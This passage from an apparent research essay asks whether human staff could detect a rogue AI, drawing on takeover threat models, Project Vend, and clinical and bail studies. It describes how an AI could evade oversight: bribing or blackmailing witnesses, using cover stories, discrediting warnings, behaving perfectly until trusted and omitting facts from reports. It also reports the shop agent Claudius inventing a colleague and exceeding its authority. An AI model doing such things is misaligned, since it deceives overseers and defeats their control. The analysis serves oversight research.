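A rogue AI can also get potential witnesses to work for it. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) mentions AIs that pay people to act for them or blackmail people with stolen secrets. An account on X run by a language model asked its followers for money to hire a server, and eventually held more than $50 million in cryptocurrency. A witness who works for the AI, knowingly or not, is unlikely to report it.

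The AI does not have to do any of this perfectly. In the earlier example, a person detected 30% of threats. If a good cover story cuts the share of signs she recognises from three-quarters to one-quarter, that figure falls to 10%. If the AI can also discredit half the warnings that would have got through, it falls to 5%.

In an interview recorded in July 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky said that in many ways an AI's best plan is to do absolutely nothing wrong and be as helpful and honest as it can until people have put it in charge of nearly everything. If an AI followed this plan, even a perfect witness would see no misconduct before then.

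Yudkowsky and Soares are more confident still. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence would win, although nobody can say how, just as a strong chess engine wins with moves nobody can predict. But a chess engine can see the whole board, while an AI dealing with a workplace may not know that the porter is watching, and defenders of human detection rely on such gaps in what the AI knows. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a strong enough player can win without seeing every piece, but the chess analogy can't show how strong the player would have to be.

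The book includes a story about an AI called Sable that steals a copy of itself and starts a pandemic. By Kraus's account of the story, intelligence agencies detect Sable's cyberattacks but blame human hackers. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Resources for Part II*, part of the book's online supplement, that the story is not a prediction. The story still illustrates that people can notice an attack and be wrong about who is behind it.

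### When no single event looks alarming

Paul Christiano described a more gradual failure in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that machine learning is best at pursuing easily measured goals, which can drift away from what people want. For example, automated law enforcement might reduce complaints and make people feel safer, at first by preventing crime and eventually by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints.

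Local knowledge helps up to a point. Someone whose complaint has vanished knows that the figures are wrong. Christiano expects many people to have a vague sense that something has gone wrong, and even to push for reform, but a vague sense gives them nothing specific to report. He also thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, because people really will be getting richer and experts will have reasonable grounds to disagree.

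The second half of Christiano's essay is about AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. Early on, the best way for them to gain it is to be useful and look innocuous. Christiano writes that any effort to suppress such systems depends on "some kind of epistemic advantage" over them, meaning that whoever is suppressing them must know or understand something they do not. He expects people to lose that advantage once the systems can outthink them. Defenders of human detection would reply that an electrician's advantage comes from being physically present, so she keeps it even when a system can outthink her.

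### Physical traces and clumsy beginnings

The strongest reply to Karnofsky is that an AI trying to do without people would have to build a great deal. Ajeya Cotra, whose estimates he used, says in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an interview in the magazine Asterisk, that it would need factories, mines, chip plants and power stations, with robots to run them all. Building and running these would bring it into contact with many suppliers, inspectors and neighbours. Even if each contact had only a 5% chance of exposing the plan, twenty independent contacts would have a 64% chance of exposing it. Kraus similarly says that every obstacle in the story of Sable is also an opportunity for people to make its progress harder.

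As with the ten electricians, though, one good cover story could deal with all twenty. The calculation also assumes that the AI does the building. Karnofsky expects people to do most of it, because it is profitable, and to put AI in charge of large numbers of robots and weapons. Everyone could then see a new power station, but it would not be evidence of a rogue AI. In a November 2026 interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano argued that people could have very little chance of controlling even a system trained entirely inside a data centre. If he is right, an AI that lacks experience outside the data centre will not necessarily be clumsy when it first deals with the world.

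Another reply is that people may catch early systems even if they could never catch later ones. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky himself said that making takeover very hard while AI is roughly human-level would leave people better placed to get useful work from it, including work on controlling its successors. On this view, human detection needs to work only for a limited time, though how long is unclear and it may be short. In his interview with Patel, Christiano gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, if nothing slows development.

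Yudkowsky and Soares agree that people catch clumsy AIs, but they doubt that catching them will help. "Superintelligences don't give warning shots," they write in *Will there be warning shots?*, also in the supplement. They argue that any warning will come from a much weaker system and that people will draw the wrong lesson from it. When an airliner crashes, they say, investigators find out exactly what failed, whereas an AI company retrains its model until the bad behaviour is rare. Kraus objects that they assume society will reach superintelligence without noticing the danger, when job losses, scams and autonomous weapons may alarm people well before then.

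Christiano thinks that if people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one, and that they may not respond properly without a clear warning. An alert technician could therefore make a firm safer at first but more complacent later, unless someone records what she caught and treats it as evidence about the AI.

### Questions that evidence could answer

Both camps accept that people notice things and that clumsy systems give themselves away. They differ on the following questions:

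1. How much of what insiders know can a model already reproduce from public text and company records? If it can answer most questions that only staff should be able to answer, the knowledge has largely moved already.
2. When people and algorithms judge the same cases, do people catch threats that the algorithms miss, and how many false alarms do they raise along the way?
3. When capable human criminals, spies and hackers tried to stay hidden, how often did a bystander notice them, and was it early enough to prevent the harm?
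4. Who first noticed the AI agents that have already misbehaved, and how long did it take? Discoveries by people who had not read the logs would favour the defenders.
5. Can an AI predict what a particular person will notice, and can it talk her out of her suspicion afterwards?
6. Do firms record their employees' knowledge faster than the employees acquire more of it?
7. How many people must a seriously harmful plan involve before the harm is irreversible? Defenders need the answer to be a fairly large number, and for some plans it may be zero.

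## How much unwritten knowledge models already have

When people write, they record more than they mean to. A mechanic who asks a forum for help because his pump whines whenever the filter clogs also describes what a clogged filter sounds like. A nurse who shares a workaround reveals that her ward ignores a rule. Photographs show whatever was on the bench behind the subject, and transcripts show when a good interviewer stopped talking. A language model learns by predicting the next word across vast amounts of such text, so it can absorb regularities that no single writer meant to record.

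Models learn unwritten knowledge best when it concerns things that recur in many places. Thousands of people own the same pump, and many of them post complaints about it. The habits of a single office leave far fewer traces, mostly in private messages. People also post about a pump when it whines but rarely when it sounds fine, so a model trained on their posts may know a lot about faults in general and rather little about what is normal in a particular building.

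### Copying the best agents

The clearest evidence that a model can learn skills nobody has spelled out comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small American businesses by text chat. The agents' firm introduced an assistant that suggested replies during chats and was built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model.

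The developer had trained the assistant on a large set of support chats labelled with their results, such as whether the agent solved the problem and how long it took, and had given extra weight to chats by top performers. Good agents have habits that are hard to put in a manual. For example, they ask more questions before offering a solution, which takes longer at first but stops them from solving the wrong problem. The model could learn this habit without anyone writing it down, because the questions appear in the transcripts.

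Agents who used the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and less skilled agents resolved 30% more. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. When the software went down, people who had been using it still did better than before they had it. Less skilled agents also began to write more like skilled ones. The most skilled agents gained little speed, and the quality of their chats fell slightly, as one might expect if the assistant was mostly suggesting what they already did.

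Managers decided who got the assistant first, which could have biased the result, though the result held up under several checks. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, avoided this problem by giving support agents access to an AI assistant at random. Agents with access identified customers' problems faster, finished their chats sooner and got higher ratings.

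Support chat is an unusually easy case because nearly everything the agent does appears in the transcript, whereas a transcript of an electrician at work would capture very little. The assistant could also link to the firm's internal documentation, which no public training set would include, and it offered no suggestions on topics where it had too few examples. The study therefore bears on organizational context as well as craft. It weakens the case for human detection, because a model many generations old could already use a firm's own methods once it was given the records. The study shows much less about personal relationships, since the customers were strangers.

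### On paper and at the bench

Laboratory biology is a harder test, because much of the skill is manual and visual. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, consists of troubleshooting questions designed to require bench experience. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the answer must include all the correct ones and no others. Random guessing would succeed about one time in 16 on questions with four statements and far less often on those with ten.

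The leading model at the time beat 94% of the expert virologists who took the test, even on questions from their own specialities. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, later gave the same test to novices from fields such as English and philosophy. Novices with AI models outscored the experts, who had the internet but no AI. Only ten novices took the written tests, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gaps are wide. On many of the tests in the study, the models did better alone than when novices used them.

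Newer models have probably moved further ahead. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the model scored 61% on a companion test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, while human experts scored 31%.

These tests measure recognition. They give the test-taker a description by someone who has already looked at the experiment and noticed that something was wrong, but nobody provides that description at the bench.

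*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in a real laboratory. In it, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete a series of tasks. They received safety training but had no teacher. One group had access to the internet, and the other had access to both the internet and the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

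| Success rate | Novices with internet only | Novices with AI as well | Experts with internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (on paper) | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (on paper) | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Growing cells (at the bench) | 55.3% | 68.8% | not tested |
| Core sequence of three tasks (at the bench) | 6.6% | 5.2% | not tested |

The advantage that AI gave novices on written tasks largely disappeared in the laboratory. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it. People with AI were more likely to grow cells successfully and did so about six days sooner, but the difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that skills such as judging by eye whether cells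 are healthy may be easier to learn from a demonstration than from text.

The trial doesn't show that models still lack tacit knowledge. So few people finished in either group that it had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. On one difficult task, the models often recommended the wrong materials, a failure of book knowledge that has little to do with unwritten skill.

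Hong and colleagues expected the cell-growing task to be difficult because it called for tacit skill that people supposedly need a mentor to learn. Yet more than half of the people with only the internet succeeded, so much of that knowledge was apparently available online.

The trial also measured what novices could get out of the models, which is less than what the models could recognise. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture. A novice who didn't notice that her cells looked wrong had nothing to ask about, however well the model could have answered. For physical observation, then, the paper tests suggest that models already have much of the expert's ability to interpret a sign, while the bench trial is a reminder that someone still has to see the sign and report it. (Cameras could change this.)

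### Running a shop

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office, with help from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claude, under the name Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by text message, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work.

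Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an AI shopkeeper, Claudius, that knew a good deal about shops in general but made serious mistakes about the one it ran. It quickly found suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk that a customer had requested. But it charged $3 for a Coke Zero when the staff fridge next to it had the same drink for free. It offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers. It also discussed restocking with a colleague named Sarah who did not exist, told customers to send money to an account it had made up, and promised to deliver goods in person wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

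Claudius kept selling Coke Zero at $3 even after a customer told it that employees could get the drink for free. No training set contains a local fact like that, but Claudius had been told it and failed to act on it. Similarly, it agreed to abolish discount codes after an employee pointed out the problem, then brought them back within days.

By December, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) was in a second phase, with newer models, a customer database, and a rule that Claudius, the AI running the shop, must research prices and delivery times before quoting them. The shop now rarely lost money in a given week. Anthropic credits procedures such as this rule in particular, and calls them a kind of institutional memory.

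Customers could still fool it. During a vote on a name for a new AI manager, one employee said that their whole part of the organization had backed a particular choice. Claudius accepted this without evidence and ended up announcing that a human colleague called Mihir had been elected chief executive. When another employee reported shoplifting, Claudius proposed messaging the unidentified thieves and tried to hire the employee as a guard for $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the wage was well below California's minimum.

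The eventual AI manager, Seymour Cash, ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, and Anthropic says it shared many of its blind spots. Both were ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a price fixed months ahead, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids it. The employee caught the mistake with a fact about federal law that the models had very probably read. If so, they failed to use knowledge they already had, like the mother who could have made the toy from marbles.

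The false vote is better evidence that the model lacked local knowledge. Claudius knew the staff only through their messages, and a colleague who had lunch with them would have had a much better idea of who was joking. Ignorance may not be the only cause, though, because Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful. A rogue AI that was less eager to please could be harder to trick, even if it knew just as little about the staff.

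The vending business kept improving. After a year, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026), "I don't actually think humans can do much better". He has an obvious interest in saying so, but Anthropic's account also shows the losses shrinking.

His company's next shop went less smoothly. Andon Market opened in San Francisco in April 2026 under an AI manager called Luna, which had $100,000 to spend and $60,000 left by September. Bloomberg headlined its 2026 article on the shop *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which quotes reports by SFGate and IEEE Spectrum, describes how Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover built into the floor for a loose coaster in photographs and asked the clerk, Felix Carson, to pick it up.

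Anyone standing in the shop could check by touching the cover with a foot. Luna could see the cover in the photographs but didn't recognize it, a rather basic error that better image models may not make. It's more telling that Luna kept repeating the mistake, which a new employee would make only once.

Carson sometimes ignored Luna's requests to check something in the back because he didn't want to leave the sales floor unattended, though he still called Luna a decent manager. But Luna had trouble remembering even organizational context it had created itself. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that when Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, it had forgotten its own written policy and needed reminding.

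Kapoor and Narayanan's argument would predict an AI that runs one shop well after a year and then stumbles in a new one, since they expect AI developers to have to learn some organizations one at a time. The comparison between the two shops is loose, because a boutique is a harder business than a vending machine and many human owners lose money on boutiques.

### Doing the work of a research group

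Models have a better chance at office work, since most of it already happens on a computer. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has been testing models on its own staff's work. In February 2026, its researcher Anson Ho tried to get AI agents to do three tasks like his own, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each. The agents failed all three.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) extended the exercise to regular tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather the context and use the tools themselves, and Epoch judged the results as it would judge a person's. The two highest-scoring models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

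In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of general benchmarks. A model's general capability evidently doesn't determine how useful it will be in a particular workplace.

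It's less clear that the models fell short because they lacked inside knowledge. In the research tasks, Hong found that they reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings, which would be faults in any organization. One result is consistent with a lack of inside knowledge. On an analysis of a data centre, two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor, though not of an employee. A contractor is roughly someone who has the skills but not the organizational context. However, Epoch may also just expect less of contractors.

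Using Epoch as a test case favors models in one respect, because Epoch publishes much of its research and explains its methods. Models have had far less chance to read about an ordinary warehouse or accounts department.

### Craft, place and access

General craft seems easier to learn from public text than the facts of one place. Models can answer troubleshooting questions better than virologists, while Claudius needed months of added tools and procedures to run a fridge at a profit. But the support assistant learned local ways too once it had the records, so the two kinds of knowledge differ mainly in who holds the data. A model can also fail to use facts it has, as Claudius did with both local facts, like the free drinks, and general ones, like the onion law.

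An electrician's skill alone does little to stop a rogue AI from anticipating what she will do. An AI trained on public text has read what overheating cable smells like and what electricians usually check. It is much less likely to know that the third rack in her building has always run warm, or that she eats lunch beside it.

The evidence is thinner on the other two sources of human knowledge, personal relationships and off-network signals. On relationships there is little beyond Project Vend, where employees were playing tricks on models from 2025. None of these studies set out to test off-network signals. The shoplifting report comes closest, because Claudius could not see people taking things from its fridge and had to rely on what an employee chose to tell it. An AI in that position can miss what is happening around it, and people can deceive it, which gives overseers an advantage that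 people rarely discuss.

How long the advantage lasts depends on what the AI can read. A rogue AI that has just copied itself onto another company's servers may know as little about the staff as Claudius did in its first month. An agent that has handled the company's email for a year is more like the support assistant.

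## Whether human knowledge adds to what an algorithm detects

A clerk can know a lot about her office that no model has access to and still be no better than a model at spotting trouble. She may not connect what she knows to the invoice she is checking, or she may make the connection but defer to the computer. The best evidence on how often people's extra knowledge helps comes from hospitals and courts, where researchers can compare thousands of human decisions with an algorithm's and check what later happened to the patients or defendants.

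### Telling identical patients apart

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) shows that comparing the accuracy of experts and algorithms can miss information that only the experts have. Suppose an outcome depends on two things, X and U. The algorithm is given only X but uses it precisely. The expert sees both but notes only whether each is high or low. The algorithm can then be more accurate overall, even though only the expert has information about U.

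Alur and colleagues therefore look at cases that are identical as far as the algorithm can tell. If the expert has no private information, then among cases with the same X her prediction Ŷ carries no further information about the outcome Y. Statisticians write this as

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

and read it as "Y is independent of Ŷ given X". If the data contradict it, no algorithm limited to X can capture everything the expert knows, however sophisticated it is.

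To illustrate the test, suppose two patients arrive at an emergency room with internal bleeding and the same pulse, blood pressure and blood results. The doctor admits one, who turns out to need urgent treatment, and sends home the other, who doesn't. She has made no errors, but she would have made two if she had swapped her decisions. Many pairs are uninformative, because swapping doesn't change the number of errors if she admitted both patients or if both turned out to be fine.

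Suppose she got five of six informative pairs right. Coin flips would do at least that well 7 times in 64, or 11% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that she knows something extra. The full test randomly swaps decisions within pairs many times and counts how often the shuffled decisions do at least as well as the real ones.

Alur and colleagues applied this test to 3,617 patients with internal bleeding at three hospitals. They compared the doctors' decisions with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which estimates risk from nine characteristics. Among 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine, swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed errors in 2. If a swap were equally likely to add or remove errors, a result this favorable to the doctors would occur less than once in ten billion tries.

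So the doctors had private information. But a simple rule based on the score still made more correct decisions than they did:

| Who gets admitted | Share of patients admitted | Serious cases admitted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors decide | 86% | 99% | 55% |
| Everyone scoring above 1 | 80% | 98% | 60% |
| Everyone scoring above 2 | 73% | 97% | 66% |
| Everyone scoring above 7 | 40% | 73% | 79% |

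The doctors' errors were mostly unnecessary admissions, which many people would prefer to the opposite mistake. But swapping made no difference in 956 of the 1,000 pairs, so the doctors' additional knowledge changed the result in few cases. Some of that knowledge was probably ordinary. For example, the score does not include whether a patient takes blood thinners, which a doctor can find out by asking. "Private" here means only that the information is missing from nine numbers, and an AI that could read the whole medical record or question the patient would have more of it.

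A successor paper, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024), relaxes the requirement that patients be identical. It sorts the same patients into seven groups within which no simple decision tree could tell who was at risk. The doctors' decisions still carried information within the groups, but adding them to the predictions lowered the average squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that chance could explain.

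Consulting the doctors selectively worked better. One rule left decisions about a single group of patients to them and automated the other 86% of decisions. It admitted 97.4% of the serious cases. It also admitted 53.6% of the patients who didn't need a bed, while the doctors admitted 77.0% of those patients when they decided everything. Clinical guidelines call for catching at least 99% of serious cases, so a hospital probably couldn't adopt this rule as it stands. A firm overseeing AI agents might similarly get more from its staff by sending them the cases its monitors can't distinguish than by asking them to recheck everything.

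People can also add to an algorithm's predictions without extra information. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, compared radiologists with eight algorithms on 500 chest X-rays. On 148 of these, all eight algorithms reported a partly or fully collapsed lung. Three radiologists who saw only the same images correctly ruled out the condition in 19% to 48% of the patients in this group who did not have it, but missed it in 7% to 27% of those who did. In a second task, people looked at photographs of groups and guessed whether each group had solved an escape room. The most accurate of four sets of participants was right 67.3% of the time, compared with 72.2% for an algorithm, but the guesses of all four sets added information to the algorithm's predictions.

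The X-ray result should be read with some caution because the correct answer was the majority view of five other radiologists, who may share habits with the three in the test. Also, the algorithms' mistakes in that group were false alarms, while an overseer worries more about threats that every monitor has missed.

### What extra information is worth

Other researchers have varied what the experts know. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients. For each reading, the radiologists saw the X-ray alone, or with the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), predictions from an AI trained only on images, or both.

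Seeing the clinical history brought the radiologists' assessments 4% closer to the combined opinion of five chest specialists. Seeing the AI's predictions brought no significant improvement on average, although the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists did not ignore the predictions, since their assessments moved towards them. The predictions improved the assessments when the AI was confident that nothing was wrong and made them worse when it was unsure, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

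A 4% improvement is modest, and the five specialists had also read the histories, which may bias the comparison in favour of history. More importantly for AI oversight, a clinical history is a written document. The AI lacked it because privacy law and the need to review the text by hand made such records hard to collect for training. A language model with access to the hospital's files could read this private information.

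Bail judges see defendants in person, which gives them information that is harder to put in a file. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied a large mid-Atlantic city where an algorithm recommends whether to release or detain each defendant and judges often override it. Records show which released defendants missed court or faced a new arrest, but not what detained defendants would have done if released. Because cases reach judges more or less at random, the study could use the behaviour of people released by lenient judges to estimate how similar people would have behaved if strict judges had released them. It compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate to avoid confusing leniency with poor judgement.

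The overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by flipping a coin than by choosing when to override the algorithm. Overall, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10% did better.

The better judges had about as many years of experience as the others but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to dramatic events. After hearing a case in which police had arrested a released defendant for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable benefit.

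If the same pattern holds among a firm's staff, the firm will have trouble relying on their suspicions, because only a minority have knowledge worth acting on and length of service doesn't identify them. Angelova and colleagues could find the good judges because they had a long record of overrides and outcomes, but a firm has no such record for rogue AI. Staff who have just read about an AI incident might also be too quick to suspect another.

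### A doctor's unease and a nurse's chart

The bail study measures how well people do when they overrule an algorithm, but a human detector's main job would be to catch what other checks have missed. Van den Bruel and colleagues (2012) measured something close to this in *Clinicians' Gut Feeling About Serious Infections in Children*, a study of 3,890 children who saw doctors in Flanders. After examining them, the doctors judged that 3,369 were not seriously ill, but also recorded whether they had a feeling that something was wrong anyway.

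Six of those 3,369 children later went to hospital with a serious infection. The doctors had felt uneasy about two of the six, and about 44 children who had no such infection. Acting on that feeling could have caught a third of the missed cases, with 22 false alarms for each one. The odds of serious infection were about 25 times higher among the children the doctors felt uneasy about than among all 3,369.

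Among the circumstances of the visit, a parent's concern that this illness was unlike any the child had had before most often accompanied the doctor's unease. The parent had local knowledge of what was normal for that child, and the doctor could act on it. This is perhaps the most encouraging result for human detection, because people caught some of what a competent check had missed. But it rests on six children, and one more or one fewer catch would have changed the share caught from a third to a half or a sixth. The check that failed was also the doctor's own examination, and a doctor's unease may compensate less well for a machine's errors than for her own.

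Nurses who sense that a patient is getting worse tend to check on them more often, including at night, and to add comments to their chart, sometimes before their vital signs look alarming. An early-warning system called CONCERN uses these charting patterns to predict which patients will deteriorate. *Real-Time Surveillance System for Patient Deterioration* (Rossetti et al., 2025) reports a year-long randomised trial of CONCERN covering 74 hospital units and 60,893 hospital stays. Where care teams could see CONCERN's warnings, patients' risk of death was 35.6% lower and their stays were about a tenth shorter. Unplanned transfers to intensive care were about 25% more common, possibly because staff acted on the warnings.

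CONCERN both supports and weakens the case for human detection. The nurses' worry evidently contained information that hospitals had been failing to use. That information was partly tacit, since the pattern could show that a nurse was worried even if she had not written down that she was, or why. But an algorithm learned to detect the worry from the traces it left, without anyone having to explain it or even intend to inform the algorithm.

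*COMPLLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) describes a more deliberate search for human knowledge. One of its language models reads radiologists' reports alongside an image model's prediction of heart trouble, and picks out findings in the report. Training rewards the language model for findings that would improve a decision beyond what the prediction already allows, so it learns to look for what the radiologist noticed and the image model missed.

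A firm could use the same approach to protect itself. If a technician starts visiting one server room twice as often as her schedule requires, an AI monitor could treat the visits as a warning before she files a report. But a rogue AI with access to the door records could also notice the visits and learn that she suspects something. In both cases the information comes from her behavior, just as CONCERN would have little data to use if nurses stopped making extra checks.

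### How people waste what they know

Even people with useful knowledge often do worse with an algorithm's help than the algorithm would alone. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together performed worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025) propose an explanation they call naive advice weighting. People settle on a fixed compromise between their own judgement and the algorithm's, whether or not they know anything special about the case. Suppose a shop manager always averages her forecast with the algorithm's. The algorithm forecasts sales of 100 umbrellas, but she expects 200 because she has heard about an outdoor festival. She orders 150, which is too few. On an ordinary day, she has no special knowledge and guesses 120 on a whim,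 so she orders 110 when the algorithm's forecast of 100 was better.

In an experiment where people predicted demand for products, this habit raised their errors by 20% to 61%. Showing them which factors the algorithm used cut their errors by about a quarter. Likewise, a clerk who knows that an AI monitor reads invoices but not the post can better judge when to overrule it than one who has only heard that it is 90% accurate.

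Algorithms can also change the consequences a person faces for acting on her knowledge. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not in others. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30–40%. One possible explanation, consistent with the results, is that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, for instance by shielding her from some of the blame if it goes wrong. An all-clear from a monitor might similarly discourage a technician from reporting a noise, because she could point to the all-clear if she wrongly stayed quiet but would have only herself to blame for a false alarm.

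The algorithms discussed so far have been honest. Guo and Spiess study systems that choose which facts about a case to show a busy person. They point out that such a system can't misstate the facts, but could still deceive by leaving out the most relevant ones if its aims differ from its user's. They also distinguish readers who take the facts at face value from readers who ask why the system chose them. A supervisor reading log entries selected by an AI needs to ask why it chose them, and even then she has to guess what is missing.

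### When overlap removes the benefit

Agarwal and colleagues traced the radiologists' trouble with AI advice to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, while giving their own evidence close to full weight. That wasted useful advice but couldn't alone have made their decisions worse. The harm came from what economists call correlation neglect. The radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own evidence, though both were based on the same X-ray.

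A technician could make the same mistake. Suppose she hears an odd noise and thinks there is an even chance that someone is misusing a machine. She checks the activity log and finds nothing. If a clean log is five times as likely without misuse as with it, the chance of misuse falls to 1 in 6, which is still high enough to justify a phone call. Then the AI monitor reports that all is well. If the monitor has read only the same log, its report adds no evidence. But if she treats it as fresh evidence of the same strength, her estimate drops to 1 in 26, and she doesn't make the call.

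*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who make this mistake. Its key quantity is overlap, the share of the AI's information that is redundant given what the person already knows.

- With low overlap, people benefit from AI advice even though they combine it badly.
- With medium overlap, advice from a weak AI makes them worse, and only a sufficiently capable AI helps.
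- With high overlap, the advice never makes the person the best option. It is best to leave the decision to the person while the AI is weak, and to the AI once it is strong.

In all three cases, automation eventually becomes the better option if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. This conclusion assumes that the AI's signal is honest, which a firm worried about rogue AI can't take for granted. The result on overlap is more useful to such a firm, because it suggests asking the technician what she thinks before she sees the monitor's verdict, and treating her alarm as a separate reason to investigate rather than combining the two opinions.

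Overlap also matters to someone who reasons perfectly but doesn't know how good the AI is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when such a person can be sure of gaining from an AI's predictions. If she knew its track record exactly, any new information in them would help. If she doesn't, then in their main model she can guarantee a gain only when

γ < δv

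Here γ is the largest covariance she thinks possible between her errors and the AI's, δ is the smallest covariance she thinks possible between the AI's predictions and the truth, and v is the fraction of the variation in her own predictions that is noise. If the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, γ is zero or less and any δ above zero is enough. Otherwise the condition is harder to meet, especially for good experts. With δ = 0.5, γ can be as high as 0.2 for someone whose predictions are 40% noise, but only 0.05 for someone whose predictions are 10% noise.

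A firm that trusts its monitors but can't measure how good its staff are has the same problem in reverse. Byun and Wilder compared people with language models on forecasting and social science questions and found that the two groups' errors were positively correlated, which is the difficult case. Telling the models to concentrate on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but didn't reliably remove it. As the earlier arithmetic on joint misses showed, even a weak correlation can cancel out the contribution of a person who misses most threats.

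Forecasting may be an unfavourable test of whether human knowledge adds to an algorithm's, because people and models answer forecasting questions from much the same public information. An electrician who smells hot cable has evidence that no forecasting model could have read about. Her errors should overlap less with those of a monitoring algorithm, but this is an untested guess.

### Whether anyone could have trained intuition about rogue AI

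Applying these results to rogue AI is risky. Hospitals and courts handle thousands of similar cases and usually learn how they turned out. The test used by Alur and colleagues needed 1,000 matched pairs to find 44 that were informative, so a firm with two or three known incidents could not run it. A rogue AI might also change its behavior to avoid detection, which diseases don't do. Bail defendants are the closest to adversaries in these studies, since they want to look safe, and people did worst on bail decisions. But the bail data come from one city, which is too little evidence to say whether the defendants' incentive is connected to the poor results.

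In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to agree on when to trust an expert's intuition. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had studied the skill of people such as firefighters. They concluded that intuition can be trusted only if the environment is regular enough to contain cues worth learning and the person has had long practice with good feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions, and they sometimes recognise an infection before a blood test detects it. People who pick stocks or predict distant political events generally don't meet them. Kahneman and Klein also warned that an expert's confidence in an intuition does not show that it is right.

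By this standard, hardly anyone can have a trained intuition for a rogue AI that is hiding well. There have been too few cases to practise on, and the feedback is misleading, because an overseer who misses a hidden plan sees nothing go wrong, just as she would if there were no plan. Someone who supervises AI agents every day can learn to spot careless misbehaviour, because a failed test or a customer complaint soon shows her what she missed. But she learns only from the agents that get caught, and her employer may replace the model just as she gets used to it.

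A technician's feeling that a pump sounds wrong can be trustworthy even if she has never thought about AI, because pumps are regular, she has listened to them for years, and she finds out when she is wrong. But this applies only to her judgment that something is wrong with the pump. She has not had the same practice in judging whether an AI is responsible, so a firm would do well to take her alarm seriously and have someone else look for the cause.

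Firms could also give staff the practice they lack by staging incidents and telling them afterwards what they had overlooked. The exercises would also show which employees notice problems, much as the court records did for judges. But staff would become expert at detecting the kinds of incidents the designers stage, and a real rogue AI might behave quite differently.

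## What human observation has caught and missed in crime, espionage and cyberattacks

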